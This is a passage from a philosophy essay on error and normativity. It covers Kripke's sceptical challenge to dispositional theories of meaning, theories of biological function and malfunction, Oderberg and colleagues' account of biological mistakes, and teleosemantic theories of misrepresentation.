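Defenders of dispositions can reply that only those that would show under ideal conditions count. Even fragility needs such a qualification, since a fragile glass wrapped in blankets may survive a blow. Similarly, what a person means by "+" would depend on the answers she gives when she is awake, sober and paying attention.

Kripke tested the reply on numbers too long to read out in a lifetime. The girl has no disposition to give the sum of two such numbers, so she might mean *skaddition*, which matches addition for all the numbers she could ever handle and gives 5 for the rest. To exclude skaddition, the dispositionalist has to say what she would answer if she could handle larger numbers. The dispositionalist could describe the change in purely physical terms, such as a longer life and more brain tissue. Kripke replied that nobody knows what would happen to her then,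 and that she might go mad or start to follow a quus-like rule. Alternatively, the dispositionalist could suppose that she gains whatever she needs to carry out her intentions about large numbers. She would then give the sum if she intended to add, but the theory was supposed to explain what makes it true that she intends to add.

The same problem arises for the calculator under ordinary conditions. We can specify a full battery, a dry room and a temperature of twenty degrees without mentioning any norm, but the calculator with the solder prints 5 in those conditions too. To exclude it, we would have to add that the circuit contains no stray solder, and in a machine meant to compute quus, the solder isn't stray because it belongs there. We can always list conditions in which a given device behaves as an adder, but to choose them we must first decide that it should be one.

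*Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* offers the dispositionalist another defence, arguing that for many ordinary words the idea of a disposition to make systematic mistakes is incoherent. This is plausible for some words. If a man calls a certain shade red in every light, and still does so after looking again and comparing it with other shades, it is hard to say what he could be getting wrong about his own word "red". But then he has no disposition to err, so the defence doesn't show how to recognise one where it does seem to exist, as in the boy who says that 6 + 5 is 10.

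Kripke probably overstated the problem about large numbers. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, points out that people have relevant dispositions even where they can't complete the calculation. A person asked to add 1 to a numeral ending in 7 changes the 7 to an 8 and ignores the digits in front of it, however many there are. She will also reject 5 as the sum of two immensely long numbers without adding them. These dispositions rule out skaddition. They may not rule out a function whose result differs from addition's by one digit for some numbers too large for anyone to add, but that is much less disturbing than the original puzzle about 68 and 57. The problem about error remains, because it didn't depend on large numbers.

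### The simplest pattern

Another reply is that the girl means addition because addition is the simplest function that fits her answers, or nearly fits them. This would also allow for mistakes. If a calculator has printed a thousand sums correctly and then prints 5, the simplest explanation is that it adds and has gone wrong once.

Burgess reports two of Kripke's answers to the appeal to simplicity. The first is that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity. The second is that any measure would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about it. DeLancey's *Wittgenstein’s Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* summarises a further answer, that simplicity doesn't justify anything. Even if 125 continues the simplest pattern, we still need to explain why the girl should continue that one.

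An everyday case supports Kripke. A card reader on a bus adds up a passenger's fares during the day but never charges more than £5, so three fares of £2 come to £5. That total is correct because the bus company wanted a cap, and a mechanic who made the reader charge £6 would be introducing a fault. But by the simplicity test, the reader is adding without a cap and makes a mistake on the third journey, because addition is simpler than addition with a cap and the reader's totals fit both on most days, when passengers make only one or two journeys.

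Followers of David Lewis have a version that doesn't depend on what people find simple. They think some distinctions exist in nature, whatever anyone's interests are. Burgess compares these distinctions to the planes along which a crystal will split. A diamond-cutter's taps are few and clumsy, but the stone still splits along one of its planes, and we can then judge further taps by that plane. Similarly, the girl's few answers might be enough to attach her "+" to addition. Burgess finds this incredible but offers no argument against it. Even if he dismisses it too quickly, the proposal still implies that facts about her alone don't make her answers right or wrong. It also doesn't help with the card reader, whose correct function is an artificial one that the company chose.

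### What seems fitting to a learner

Hannah Ginsborg replies in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) that a person who says 125 is not only disposed to say it but also takes it to be appropriate, given how she has used "plus" before. Ginsborg calls this appropriateness *primitive* because the learner doesn't first have to grasp a rule and see that her answer complies with it. For example, a child who has heard "two, four, six" may say "eight" and feel that it belongs there, long before she could explain what an even number is.

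*Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge* describes Ginsborg as seeking a middle course between the two sides of a dilemma that Kripke posed. A bare disposition makes no answer correct. But if meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state that nothing else explains, it is mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover every possible sum. Kripke called this second option "desperate". Ginsborg's learner needs no such state, only a sense of how to go on. Haddock's critical paper *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'* (2011) reports her claim that this account avoids the regress of rules explaining rules and makes sense of the idea that meaning is normative.

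Finding an answer fitting doesn't make it fitting, though her description of learning is attractive. The boy who says that 6 + 5 is 10 presumably feels that 10 belongs there. He would feel the same whether he was adding badly or working out some other function well, so his teacher can't tell from the feeling which he is doing. The feeling does show that, unlike a calculator, he cares about getting the answer right, but something else has to determine which answer is right.

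Others object on different grounds. Alexander Miller's *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) finds her answer to the problem of large numbers inadequate and argues, against her, that a speaker's understanding of a word guides their use of it. Tim Thornton's *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity* (2015) distinguishes two versions of the view, one in which the learner has no conception of the norm and one in which the learner has a local conception. Thornton rejects the first. That seems wise, because a learner who could not grasp the difference between fitting and unfitting would be hard to tell from one who simply says "eight".

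### Out of line with the rest

Jackman's own answer to the problem of error seems to be the best of these replies. He agrees that a word's meaning can't be identified with any single disposition to use it. But a disposition can be mistaken because it conflicts with more deeply entrenched ones. A man may be disposed to call a distant, badly lit raccoon a cat. This is a mistake because he is more firmly disposed to call the same animal a raccoon when he gets closer, and he believes that cats don't turn into raccoons as one approaches. He means by "cat" whatever makes best sense of his use of the word as a whole.

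Jackman adds that the sceptic can't dismiss dispositions just because some are mistaken. People's actual uses of words are sometimes mistaken too. If that made past use irrelevant, one could claim that a man had always meant *chair* by "table" and had misapplied the word every time.

On this view, the boy's 10 could be a mistake that his other dispositions reveal. If he counts six fingers and then five more, gets 11, and withdraws his first answer, most people would agree that he had been adding badly all along. But his 10 is wrong only in comparison with the rest of what he does, and only because he takes the two answers to conflict and accepts the one he got by counting. In the version that Jackman prefers, the test is which of the sentences a speaker holds true she would still hold true if she noticed the conflicts between them and revised her beliefs.

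A calculator has no beliefs. Suppose it prints 125 for 57 + 68 but 5 for 68 + 57. Nothing in the calculator withdraws either output, and the two conflict only if the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. Order does matter in subtraction, and a subtracting machine that printed the same result for 57 − 68 and 68 − 57 would be faulty. We therefore need to know what a machine is for before we can say that its outputs conflict.

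### Beer in the fridge

If dispositions can be right or wrong as parts of a larger pattern, they begin to look like beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2002) goes further in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holding that believing something is just being disposed to do and experience certain kinds of things. This threatens the distinction between false beliefs and faulty dispositions, because if a belief is a set of dispositions and beliefs can be false, then dispositions apparently can be false too.

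Schwitzgebel gives the example of Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. People associate a cluster of dispositions with this belief, and Schwitzgebel calls that cluster the belief's *stereotype*. Joe will say that there is beer if somebody asks, go to the fridge when he wants one, feel surprised if he finds none, and be ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single one of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Joe may hide his beer from a thirsty guest because he is stingy, or keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb, and still believe that it is there. Having the belief means matching its stereotype well enough, and how close the match must be depends on the context.

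Suppose Joe matches the stereotype completely, but his flatmate has drunk the last bottle of beer. Joe's belief that there is beer in his fridge is false, yet it is hard to find a disposition of his that is false. His tendency to walk to the fridge when thirsty isn't false, since someone who wants milk has it too. His tendency to say "There's beer in my fridge" will lead him to say something false, but only the sentence itself is false.

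The pattern of Joe's dispositions is false, not any one of them. Each disposition is compatible with many different beliefs, but together they suit someone who has beer in his fridge. So a friend who knows how Joe talks, acts and reasons can tell what Joe believes, and can open the fridge to check whether he is right. Similarly, the printed sentence "the milk is off" can be true or false even though none of its letters is.

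The comparison also shows a gap in the theory. Letters make a true or false sentence only because English gives them a meaning, and the theory doesn't explain what gives Joe's pattern its content. Schwitzgebel selects the dispositions by asking which ones people associate with believing *that there is beer in the fridge*, so his description of the pattern already includes the content. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, acknowledges that an account of this kind doesn't reduce belief to anything simpler, because many of the dispositions are described in terms of other attitudes, such as wanting a beer. Schwitzgebel doesn't claim to answer Kripke's sceptic, who could still ask why the pattern amounts to a belief about beer and not about something that has coincided with beer so far.

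The distinction between a false belief and a faulty disposition therefore survives, although it no longer separates two kinds of thing in Joe's head. We find out whether his belief is false by taking the whole pattern of dispositions and checking what is in the fridge. To judge whether a single disposition is faulty, we need a standard for it. Joe's habit of leaving the fridge door open is bad because the food spoils, whatever he believes about the beer.

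### Half a belief

Sometimes a person has only part of the pattern. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Joe knows his fridge is packed with Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. We can imagine he fetches one for a guest who asks for it by name, but tells a guest who asks for beer that he has none. Schwitzgebel doesn't think there must be a yes-or-no answer to whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. It may be more accurate just to say which of the dispositions Joe has.

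Tumulty applies this to delusions. A woman with the Capgras delusion says that someone has kidnapped her husband and put an impostor in his place. But she doesn't report it to the police, and she calmly shares a bed with the supposed impostor. Tumulty holds that there may be no determinate answer to whether she believes what she says. She doesn't have to be in some other definite state either, such as imagining it, just as someone who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" doesn't have to be singing a different song.

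Tumulty is answering Lisa Bortolotti, who argues that many delusions are beliefs because ordinary beliefs are often irrational in the same ways. Tumulty accepts the comparison but concludes that some of those ordinary states may not quite be beliefs either. A drawback of this view is that people would have to give up many everyday claims about what others believe, or treat them as convenient shorthand. But it accounts for why the woman doesn't call the police, which anyone who fully believed her story would have reason to do.

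If it is indeterminate whether she believes that her husband has gone, it is also indeterminate whether she has a false belief about it. What she says is false either way, because he is at home. Her words also don't match her conduct, which is a different fault. Tumulty says that the stereotype for a belief is normative in two senses. First, many of the dispositions in it are dispositions to follow norms, such as not affirming something while also affirming its opposite. Second, having the belief consists in meeting people's expectations of someone who has it. When somebody doesn't act on what he claims to believe, people point this out and expect him to change how he acts or give up the claim.

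A man who says he trusts his brother, but counts the change whenever his brother has been to the shops, is inconsistent whether or not his brother is honest. He could remove the inconsistency by no longer counting the change or by no longer saying he trusts his brother, and he could do either without finding out whether his brother has ever stolen from him.

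## Norms from function: malfunction, failure and mistake

A heart that stops pumping has failed, even though it has no beliefs and nobody wrote a specification for it. Nobody could have said that Kripke's computing device from the sky had failed, however well they knew its circuits. The heart seems to differ because it has a *function*, which is what a part, organism or artefact is for, as opposed to whatever else it does. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but a heart that pumped silently would have nothing wrong with it. A *malfunction* is a thing's failure to perform its function because something in it is defective. If facts about nature settle what hearts are for, there are norms even for things that have neither beliefs nor a designer.

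### What hearts are for

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied this idea to natural selection. On the resulting *selected-effects* theory, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour the trait in earlier generations. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than their rivals, and the offspring inherited similar hearts, so the function of a heart today is to pump. The selection has to be fairly recent, or an organ that stopped being useful long ago would keep its old function.

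A heart's function comes from history, so a heart that cannot pump still has it. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, quotes Millikan's remark that members of such categories can always be "diseased, malformed, injured, broken". The norm also does not depend on what usually happens. A sperm cell's function is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all sperm cells die without doing so.

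Neander offers the theory as an analysis of what biologists mean by "function", while Millikan offers it as a theoretical definition, which we should judge by how much it explains. She and others hope to use it to explain, among other things, how a state in a brain can misrepresent the world.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the assumption that functions explain why organs exist. Hearts bring about circulation, so he thinks that circulation can't be what brought about hearts. (Defenders of selected effects can reply that the pumping of *earlier* hearts did help to cause today's.) Cummins looks instead at how a larger system manages to do what it does. On an assembly line, a worker may whistle, gossip and tighten bolts, but only tightening bolts helps to explain how the line turns out cars, so that is the worker's function. Philosophers call this a *causal-role* function.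 Slightly simplified, his definition is that the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis of how *s* is able to do G, if and only if:

- *x* is capable of doing F in *s*, and
- the analysis adequately explains how *s* is able to do G, partly by appealing to *x*'s capacity to do F.

For example, the circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body partly because the heart can pump. Relative to that explanation, the heart's function is to pump.

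Cummins admits that one could also analyse how the body produces its "circulatory noise", to which the heart contributes a throb. He replies that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and that the parts are organised in a complex way. An analysis of circulatory noise is of little interest by all three criteria, because it only breaks a noise down into smaller noises.

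The first condition of Cummins's definition, that a thing must be capable of performing its function, leaves little room for malfunction. A heart that has stopped for good is not capable of pumping, so pumping is not its function and it can't be failing at it. A diseased heart that pumps feebly still has the function, but the definition doesn't specify how strongly it should pump. A surgeon could use this kind of analysis to explain why a patient's circulation stopped, but she would need something else to say that the heart had gone wrong. The selected-effects theory seems to supply it, which is the main reason philosophers looking for norms in nature have preferred that theory.

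### A heart that never worked

Paul Sheldon Davies argues that the selected-effects theory can't account for malfunction either. As Sullivan-Bissett explains, his argument depends on which group of things has the function. Near Manchester in the nineteenth century, soot killed the lichen on tree trunks and darkened the bark. Birds could then easily see pale peppered moths, and dark ones spread. Selection favoured dark wings, not wings in general, so on this view only dark wings have the function. A pale moth's wings in a sooty wood aren't malfunctioning, because they don't belong to the group that has the function.

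Davies thinks the same is true of hearts. Selection favoured hearts that could pump. If only hearts that can pump have the function of pumping, a heart that can't pump doesn't have that function and so can't fail to perform it. We could widen the group to include every variant of the trait, but then we would have to say that pale wings have the function of hiding moths on sooty bark, which is false. He concludes that the theory fails either way.

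Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument doesn't affect most hearts that don't work. A heart that pumped for sixty years before disease stopped it began as a member of the right group. Davies assumes that it left the group when it lost the ability to pump, but he gives no argument for this, and a defender of the theory can reject it. The reply seems right, since a burst tyre is still a tyre.

Hearts that are defective from birth are harder to account for, because they may never have been able to pump. For these, Sullivan-Bissett proposes a group wider than hearts that can pump but narrower than every variant of the trait. An organ belongs to this group if it has one of a set of physical structures and descends from organs that had one of those structures and that selection favoured for pumping. The set includes any structure produced by a developmental process similar enough to the one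 that built the ancestors' hearts. Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000. Mutations in a single gene, TBX5, commonly leave a defect in the wall between the left and right sides of the heart. An organ with this defect is plainly still a heart by structure and descent, so it can malfunction, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue is not a heart.

The example is mild because a heart with a defective wall still pumps. But the same verdict follows from her conditions for a heart that could never pump, provided it developed in nearly the usual way. It remains vague how close to usual the development must be. She speaks of a "reasonable attempt" at building a heart, and although she says this is only a metaphor, a critic may suspect that she is assuming some idea of what a heart ought to be. Her proposal also has an odd consequence for creatures without a history.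 If lightning in a swamp assembled a perfect copy of a man, then on her account his heart would have no function and nothing could go wrong with it, though any doctor who examined him would disagree.

I think Sullivan-Bissett has shown only that a historical theory can allow for malfunction without contradicting itself, which is all she set out to show. Davies also doubts that a trait's history could impose a standard on its descendants. Suppose a family has run a bakery for six generations. That explains why the youngest son owns a bread oven, but it doesn't follow that he ought to bake. Defenders of historical theories, such as Justin Garson, answer that the norms of function have nothing to do with what anybody ought to do. A heart counts as working or defective by comparison with what earlier hearts did, whether or not anyone approves. This is a norm only in the sense of a standard for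 sorting cases, but a heart could hardly be subject to any other kind.

### The sundial nobody built

Selection is less help in explaining the functions of artefacts. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that a newly invented gadget may have a clear function even though evolution has never selected it. For example, the first corkscrew had the function of pulling corks before anyone had used it.

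Cummins explains such cases by the maker's reasons. A sundial has a pointer because its builder believed the pointer's shadow would show the time. That belief would explain why the pointer is there even if the builder was wrong about where the sun would fall. So Cummins allows that we can sometimes say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it cannot prevent any. He discounts this usage in his own theory because scientists mostly study things such as brains and societies, where designers' intentions are absent or a poor guide.

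Users can also give a thing a function. Cummins imagines that a piece of stone fell from the ceiling of an ancient building and stuck upright in a mosaic of the zodiac, and that local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Nobody put the stone there, but telling the time may well be its function now, just as sharpening knives is the function of a stone that someone regularly uses for that.

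An artefact may therefore have to meet several people's standards. Suppose a designer specifies a kettle that switches itself off when the water boils, but the factory fits the wrong switch and the kettle boils dry. The kettle departs from the design, and fitting the specified switch will repair it. If the designer had specified the wrong switch, every kettle built to the design would boil dry. The factory would have made no mistake, and the design would have to change.

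Different people can also have different purposes for the same object without conflict. An iron with a burnt-out element no longer works as an iron, but it still works as a doorstop. Conflict arises when people want opposite things from the same feature. Suppose a hotel fits windows that open only ten centimetres, so that nobody falls out, and a guest who wants fresh air complains that the window is stuck. The window does what the hotel bought it to do but not what the guest wants, and we can't determine whose purpose should count by examining the hinge.

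When a hotel and its guest disagree about what a window is for, we can often settle whose purpose counts. The hotel is responsible for accidents, so it probably has the better claim. This is a judgement about the hotel and the guest, not about the window. Once somebody has named a purpose, facts about the window determine whether it serves that purpose.

### When an action is a mistake

Healthy animals also make mistakes. A broody hen, for example, will keep trying to hatch a golf ball. In *Biological Mistakes* (British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, March 2026), Oderberg, Hill and colleagues offer a theory of such cases. They believe that the capacity to make mistakes distinguishes living things from the rest of nature. Electrons cannot make mistakes, because they do whatever physical law requires.

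On their definition, an action is a mistake by a system if and only if it threatens, in the system's environment, the correct function of:

- the system itself, or
- a part or member of the system, or
- a larger whole to which the system belongs.

The *system* doesn't need a mind. It may be an organism, an enzyme, an antibody, a shoal of fish or a species. Because the definition depends on function, most of the difficulty is in its other terms.

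An *action* is something a system does, as opposed to something that happens to it. According to Oderberg and colleagues, one thing acts on another if, in an interaction between them, it survives while the other comes into existence or ceases to exist, or if it stays the same in itself while the other changes. For example, an enzyme acts on a molecule that it breaks up. A system acts on itself when one of its parts acts on another part. It may do this for an outside goal without acting on anything outside itself, like a wolf that adjusts its posture while it watches for prey. Water also acts on the salt it dissolves, and Oderberg and colleagues accept that water is an agent, though not a biological one. Agency alone therefore doesn't make mistakes possible, so the definition needs function too.

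*Correct function* here means acting effectively in one's environment, which requires at least surviving, staying healthy and whole, and reproducing. This is much broader than the function of a particular organ. In *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* (2024), Oderberg, Hill and colleagues explain that they want to stay out of the dispute between selected-effects and causal-role theories of function. A biologist can use either theory to decide what hearts are for and still ask whether an animal's behaviour is good for the animal.

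The *environment* is the time and place in which the system acts, which can be inside or outside the body. The same behaviour may be correct in one environment and mistaken in another.

An action *threatens* a function if it causes a state of affairs inconsistent with that function, or would do so unless something broke the causal link. A deer that steps in front of a car has made a mistake even if the driver brakes in time. The definition includes no minimum size for a threat, because it's doubtful that any quantity would turn a correct action into a mistake. Still, not every risk counts as a threat. Walking down any street involves some danger, but it isn't always a mistake.

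A poisoning case in *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*, by Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, illustrates the clause about larger wholes. Someone swallows ethylene glycol, a toxic liquid found in antifreeze. The enzyme alcohol dehydrogenase binds to it, which endangers the person's life. The person has made a mistake, but by this definition so has the enzyme, even though it is not defective, because it threatens the function of the organism it belongs to. Doctors can reduce the harm by giving the patient ethanol, which competes with the ethylene glycol for the enzyme.

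The definition may count too many actions as mistakes. Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025), in *On the nature of mistakes in nature*, compare two climbers who die on Everest. One went without training, a guide or proper clothing, and he made several mistakes. The other prepared well and died in a sudden avalanche, and he plausibly made none. Yet his actions also led to his death, since he would have lived if he had stayed at home. To say that he made no mistake, we have to say that the avalanche caused his death and the climb merely put him in its path. Most people would say so, but the definition uses the word "causes" without giving a test for this distinction.

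### A meteorite, a golf ball and a copying error

If a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, they stopped surviving and reproducing, but they made no mistake, because nothing they did caused their extinction. Oderberg and colleagues call this a *mere failure*. An animal with a weak immune system that catches a disease has also merely failed, even if the disease was to be expected rather than bad luck.

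An animal's failure may involve a mistake in one of its parts. An infected animal has perhaps made no mistake, but one of its antibodies has responded wrongly to the germ. Mistakes also cause failures, as when someone who is texting walks into the road and a car hits him.

Mere failure also differs from malfunction, though the two overlap. An animal crushed by an avalanche may have been working perfectly the moment before. The hardest case Oderberg and colleagues discuss is a polar bear that has been taken to the Sahara and left there, where it can't keep its temperature down. On Garson's version of the selected-effects theory, the bear's system for regulating heat isn't malfunctioning, because it would still work in the environment where selection shaped it. Oderberg and colleagues think that a body breaking down so badly is malfunctioning in a perfectly good sense, whatever its history.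 But the bear would make a mistake, rather than just overheat, only if the heat drove it to do something that hastened its death.

The hen on the golf ball is the reverse of the bear, because she has made a mistake without malfunctioning. She is trying to hatch something that will never hatch, and unless somebody moves her or gives her an egg, she will produce no chick. But nothing in her is diseased or damaged, and her eyes, legs and instincts are as good as any other hen's. Hens can't distinguish eggs from things roughly like them, and apparently nobody can train them to. Farmers even use golf balls to manage broody hens.

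A normal hen can still make a mistake, because the standards for her abilities are separate from the standards for what she does with them. The hen sitting on the golf ball has the abilities of a normal hen, but sitting on a golf ball doesn't achieve what sitting on eggs achieves. A selected-effects theorist could agree, and say that brooding has failed to perform its function in an unhelpful environment. Calling this a mistake adds that the failure came from something she did. If a fox had taken her eggs, there would also be no chick, but she would not have made a mistake.

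Such mistakes can even result from a system working well. A fish would seldom eat if it checked every feature of its prey before striking, so it responds to a few, such as length, colour and shape. This lets it strike quickly, but can also make it strike at plastic bait.

The hen's case is hard to reconcile with another paper by members of the same team. Austin and colleagues say that one requirement for a mistake is that the agent could have been in a different state. If pitcher plants had no lids, they say, keeping their traps open in dry air couldn't be a mistake, because the traps could be in no other state. By that reasoning, a hen that can't tell a golf ball from an egg doesn't seem to be making a mistake. One could reply that she can still get up and walk away. But they present the definition behind this requirement as a first attempt, to be discarded later. The 2026 definition has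 no such requirement, and its result for the hen is more plausible.

DNA copying errors are the most doubtful case. When a cell copies its DNA, it sometimes inserts the wrong chemical letter, which biologists routinely call an error. Oderberg and colleagues hold that the change is neutral in itself, and that whether it is an error depends on how it affects the organism in its environment. They think people call all mutations errors because most are harmful. But some help their bearers, and evolution couldn't proceed without them.

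Even a harmful miscopying is a mistake in the strict sense only if an agent made it. If DNA is just stored information, it isn't an agent. The enzymes that copy it are better candidates for agents, since they build chains of new letters, and some also detect and remove letters that don't match.

That checking gives some reason to doubt the paper's verdict. The enzyme removes a letter because it doesn't match the original, before the letter has affected the organism. If the enzyme's function is to copy accurately, a wrong letter departs from that function even when the organism benefits. A cook who misreads a recipe and doubles the lemon may make a better cake, but he has still misread the recipe. The paper's verdict avoids this conclusion because it rests on the view that enzymes ought to act for the benefit of the organism. One could also hold that both standards apply, so that the same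 copy is inaccurate but beneficial.

A stranger result of making the verdict depend on the environment is that the same mutation can be an error at one time and not at another. Suppose a mutation produces a two-headed fruit fly, which would do badly today, but someone freezes it for a thousand years and revives it in a world that suits two-headed flies. Oderberg and colleagues answer that the mutation was an error in the first environment and not in the second, just as driving on the left is a mistake in America and not in Britain. They add that we needn't wait until the end of time to find out whether a mutation is an error, because the question is always about a particular environment. This answer is consistent, but it means that one can't tell whether a mutation is an error from the DNA alone.

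### Is it only a way of talking?

Biologists also say that cells "decide" and that viruses "trick" them, but few would insist that these words are literal. A critic may think that an enzyme's "mistake" is just as metaphorical. Oderberg and colleagues respond that some animals, at least, really do make mistakes, and that anyone who calls the other cases metaphorical must offer a better explanation of them. They also hope to support their view indirectly, by suggesting experiments. For example, they ask whether blood platelets can mistake other proteins for collagen, which normally signals an injury, and so start to form a clot where there is no injury.

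This may be good research, but it is weak evidence that the word "mistake" is literal. A biochemist could investigate the same possibility without the word, by asking which proteins a receptor binds to. The paper grants that a biologist might arrive at such a hypothesis without thinking of mistakes, and it leaves open whether its framework will lead to discoveries. But to explain why a needless clot matters more than any other reaction, the biochemist also has to mention that it is bad for the animal.

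The paper makes a similar point with a drugged spider. Under chloral hydrate, a sedative, a spider spins a web full of holes. A critic could object that this is exactly what one would expect, given the drug. The paper agrees, but denies that it is what the spider is supposed to make, because the web won't catch enough prey. Nobody thinks that gold has failed when it doesn't dissolve in water, and the difference seems to be that a spider, unlike a piece of gold, can starve.

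Another objection is that mistakes are distinctively human because they involve carelessness, blame and free will, so attributing them to hens is anthropomorphism. Oderberg and colleagues reply that human action, attention and desire also have distinctive features, yet people still apply these words to animals, with suitable caution. We may have learned what a mistake is from our own case, but it doesn't follow that only we make them. This reply seems adequate for the hen, because calling her action a mistake requires only that she did it and that it was incorrect by some standard, and neither implies blame. It is less convincing for enzymes, because Oderberg and colleagues use a test for agency so undemanding that water passes it.

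### Mistakes by reference to somebody else

Oderberg and colleagues mention artefacts only in a footnote. They write that software, hardware and tools can make mistakes, but only by reference to a living thing that constructed them, uses them or has a purpose for them. They then put artefacts aside without arguing for the claim, but it fits the rest of their theory. The standard for a hen's behaviour comes from what keeps hens alive and lets them breed. A pocket calculator can't fall ill, and when it prints 5 for 68 + 57, things go badly for the shopkeeper using it rather than for the calculator.

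A mistake that depends on people in this way can still be real. A ten-pound note is worth ten pounds only because people treat it as money, but anyone who gives change for a twenty has made a mistake. An artefact can also make a mistake when no person has. Suppose the calculator worked when it left the factory, but years of heat then shifted a blob of solder. The engineers designed it correctly, the factory built it correctly, and the shopkeeper pressed the correct keys, but the 5 is still wrong.

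The footnote doesn't fit the formal definition as neatly, because a calculator isn't part of the shopkeeper the way an enzyme is part of a body, nor is it a member of any group he belongs to. The definition would need a further clause saying that an artefact's action is a mistake when it threatens the purpose for which somebody made it or uses it. A purpose isn't the same as anyone's welfare. A fruit machine that steadily takes a gambler's money works perfectly by its owner's standard but only harms the gambler. The footnote lists constructing, using and having a purpose as ways for a living thing to supply the standard, but it doesn't rank them, so it doesn't settle whether the hotel or the guest is right about the window.

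The standard also doesn't have to be something that anyone had in mind. Suppose that boatbuilders on a stormy coast copy the hulls of whichever boats return, and that over the years their boats come to have narrow sterns. No builder knows that a narrow stern keeps a boat from swinging round in a following sea. The stern still has that function, through something very like selection, and only because living people build and sail the boats. A new boat with a broad stern would be a worse boat, even if its builder intended it to be that way and nobody could say what was wrong with it.

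## Misrepresentation in systems too simple for belief

A broody hen that sits on a golf ball has made a mistake, but it is a separate question whether anything in her is *false*. She may not believe the ball is an egg, or have any beliefs at all. But her eyes and brain have responded to the ball, and the resulting state may represent an egg as being there. If so, that state is false, even if the hen has no false belief.

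An error can therefore involve more than bare behaviour without involving belief. *Misrepresentation* is representational error in any state with content. A railway timetable, for example, can be false without being a belief, but it gets its content from people. Nobody gave content to the states of a hen's brain, so to show that a hen misrepresents something, we need to explain how a state could have content without an author, a reader or a believer.

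### A cat or a small fox

The simplest explanation is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the crude causal theory. On this theory, a state of Joan's represents that a cat is present if and only if a cat's presence is always what causes it.

Suppose Joan sees a small fox at dusk and goes into the state that cats usually cause in her. We want to say she has mistaken a fox for a cat, but the theory doesn't allow it. Since a fox has now caused the state, the state can't represent that a cat is present. At best it represents that *a cat or a small fox* is present, which is true. Anything else that caused the state would be added to what it represents, so the state could never be false. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". Dispositionalism faced the same problem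 with the boy who says that 6 + 5 is 10.

Philosophers usually discuss the problem with a frog. Frogs flick their tongues at small, dark, moving things, and at a pond these are often flies. If somebody rolls a black pellet past the frog, it snaps at that too. Whether a state in its visual system was then false depends on what the state represented:

- *There is a fly*: false.
- *There is frog food*: false.
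- *There is something small, dark and moving*: true.

Watching the frog for longer won't show whether it was snapping at flies or at small, dark, moving things. Fodor argued that evolution doesn't settle this either. In a simplified case where the flies are the only small, dark, moving things around the pond, snapping at flies would have helped frogs survive exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because every snap at one would also be a snap at the other.

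Saying that a state represents whatever causes it in good conditions does not rule out pellets, because a frog will snap at one in perfect light. To exclude them, we would have to count a pond with pellets in it as a bad condition, and we have no reason to do so unless we already think the state is about flies or food. Kripke made the same objection to specifying ideal conditions for a calculator.

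### Bacteria in the wrong hemisphere

Fred Dretske's answer begins with *indication*. Roughly, a state indicates that something is so if the state, given some fixed background conditions, guarantees it. Nothing can indicate falsely, because smoke doesn't indicate fire if there is no fire. Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping, a state with the function of indicating flies could misrepresent by occurring when there are none. Theories that base content on function are called *teleosemantic*.

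Dretske tested the idea on ocean bacteria that can't survive in water with much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which line up with magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes down towards the north, so the magnets steer the bacteria down into the mud, where there is little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet in the right place, we can lead a bacterium up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. A northern bacterium would also swim upwards if we carried it to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes the other way.

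This looks like a mistake in a very simple creature. Whether it is a *false representation* depends on what the alignment of the magnets represents:

| Candidate content | With a bar magnet | In the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-free water lies this way | False | False |
| The earth's magnetic north lies this way | False | True |
| The magnetic field here points this way | True | True |

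The bacterium dies in both situations, whatever its magnets represent. If they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, they misrepresent it both times. If they represent only the direction of the magnetic field around them, they are correct both times and the surroundings are unsuitable, as the Sahara was for the polar bear.

Dretske thought his theory couldn't yet determine whether the magnets' function was to indicate oxygen-free water or the local magnetic field. The magnets indicate oxygen-free water *by* indicating the field, so if selection favoured them for indicating one, it favoured them for indicating both. A second way to find the mud, such as a sense for dim light, wouldn't help, because the bacterium's inner state could then have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dim light*.

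Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead of the thing itself. But this seems to imply that no innate sense can misrepresent anything, which is hard to accept. He later appears to have dropped learning as a requirement for content in general.

### What the frog needs and what it can see

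Ruth Millikan looks instead at how a state is used. On her theory, a representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and its content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to have the benefits that led selection to preserve it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap represents danger at that place and time. If a beaver slaps at a drifting log, the signal is false. It would be false even if most slaps were false alarms, provided that enough past slaps came when there was danger.

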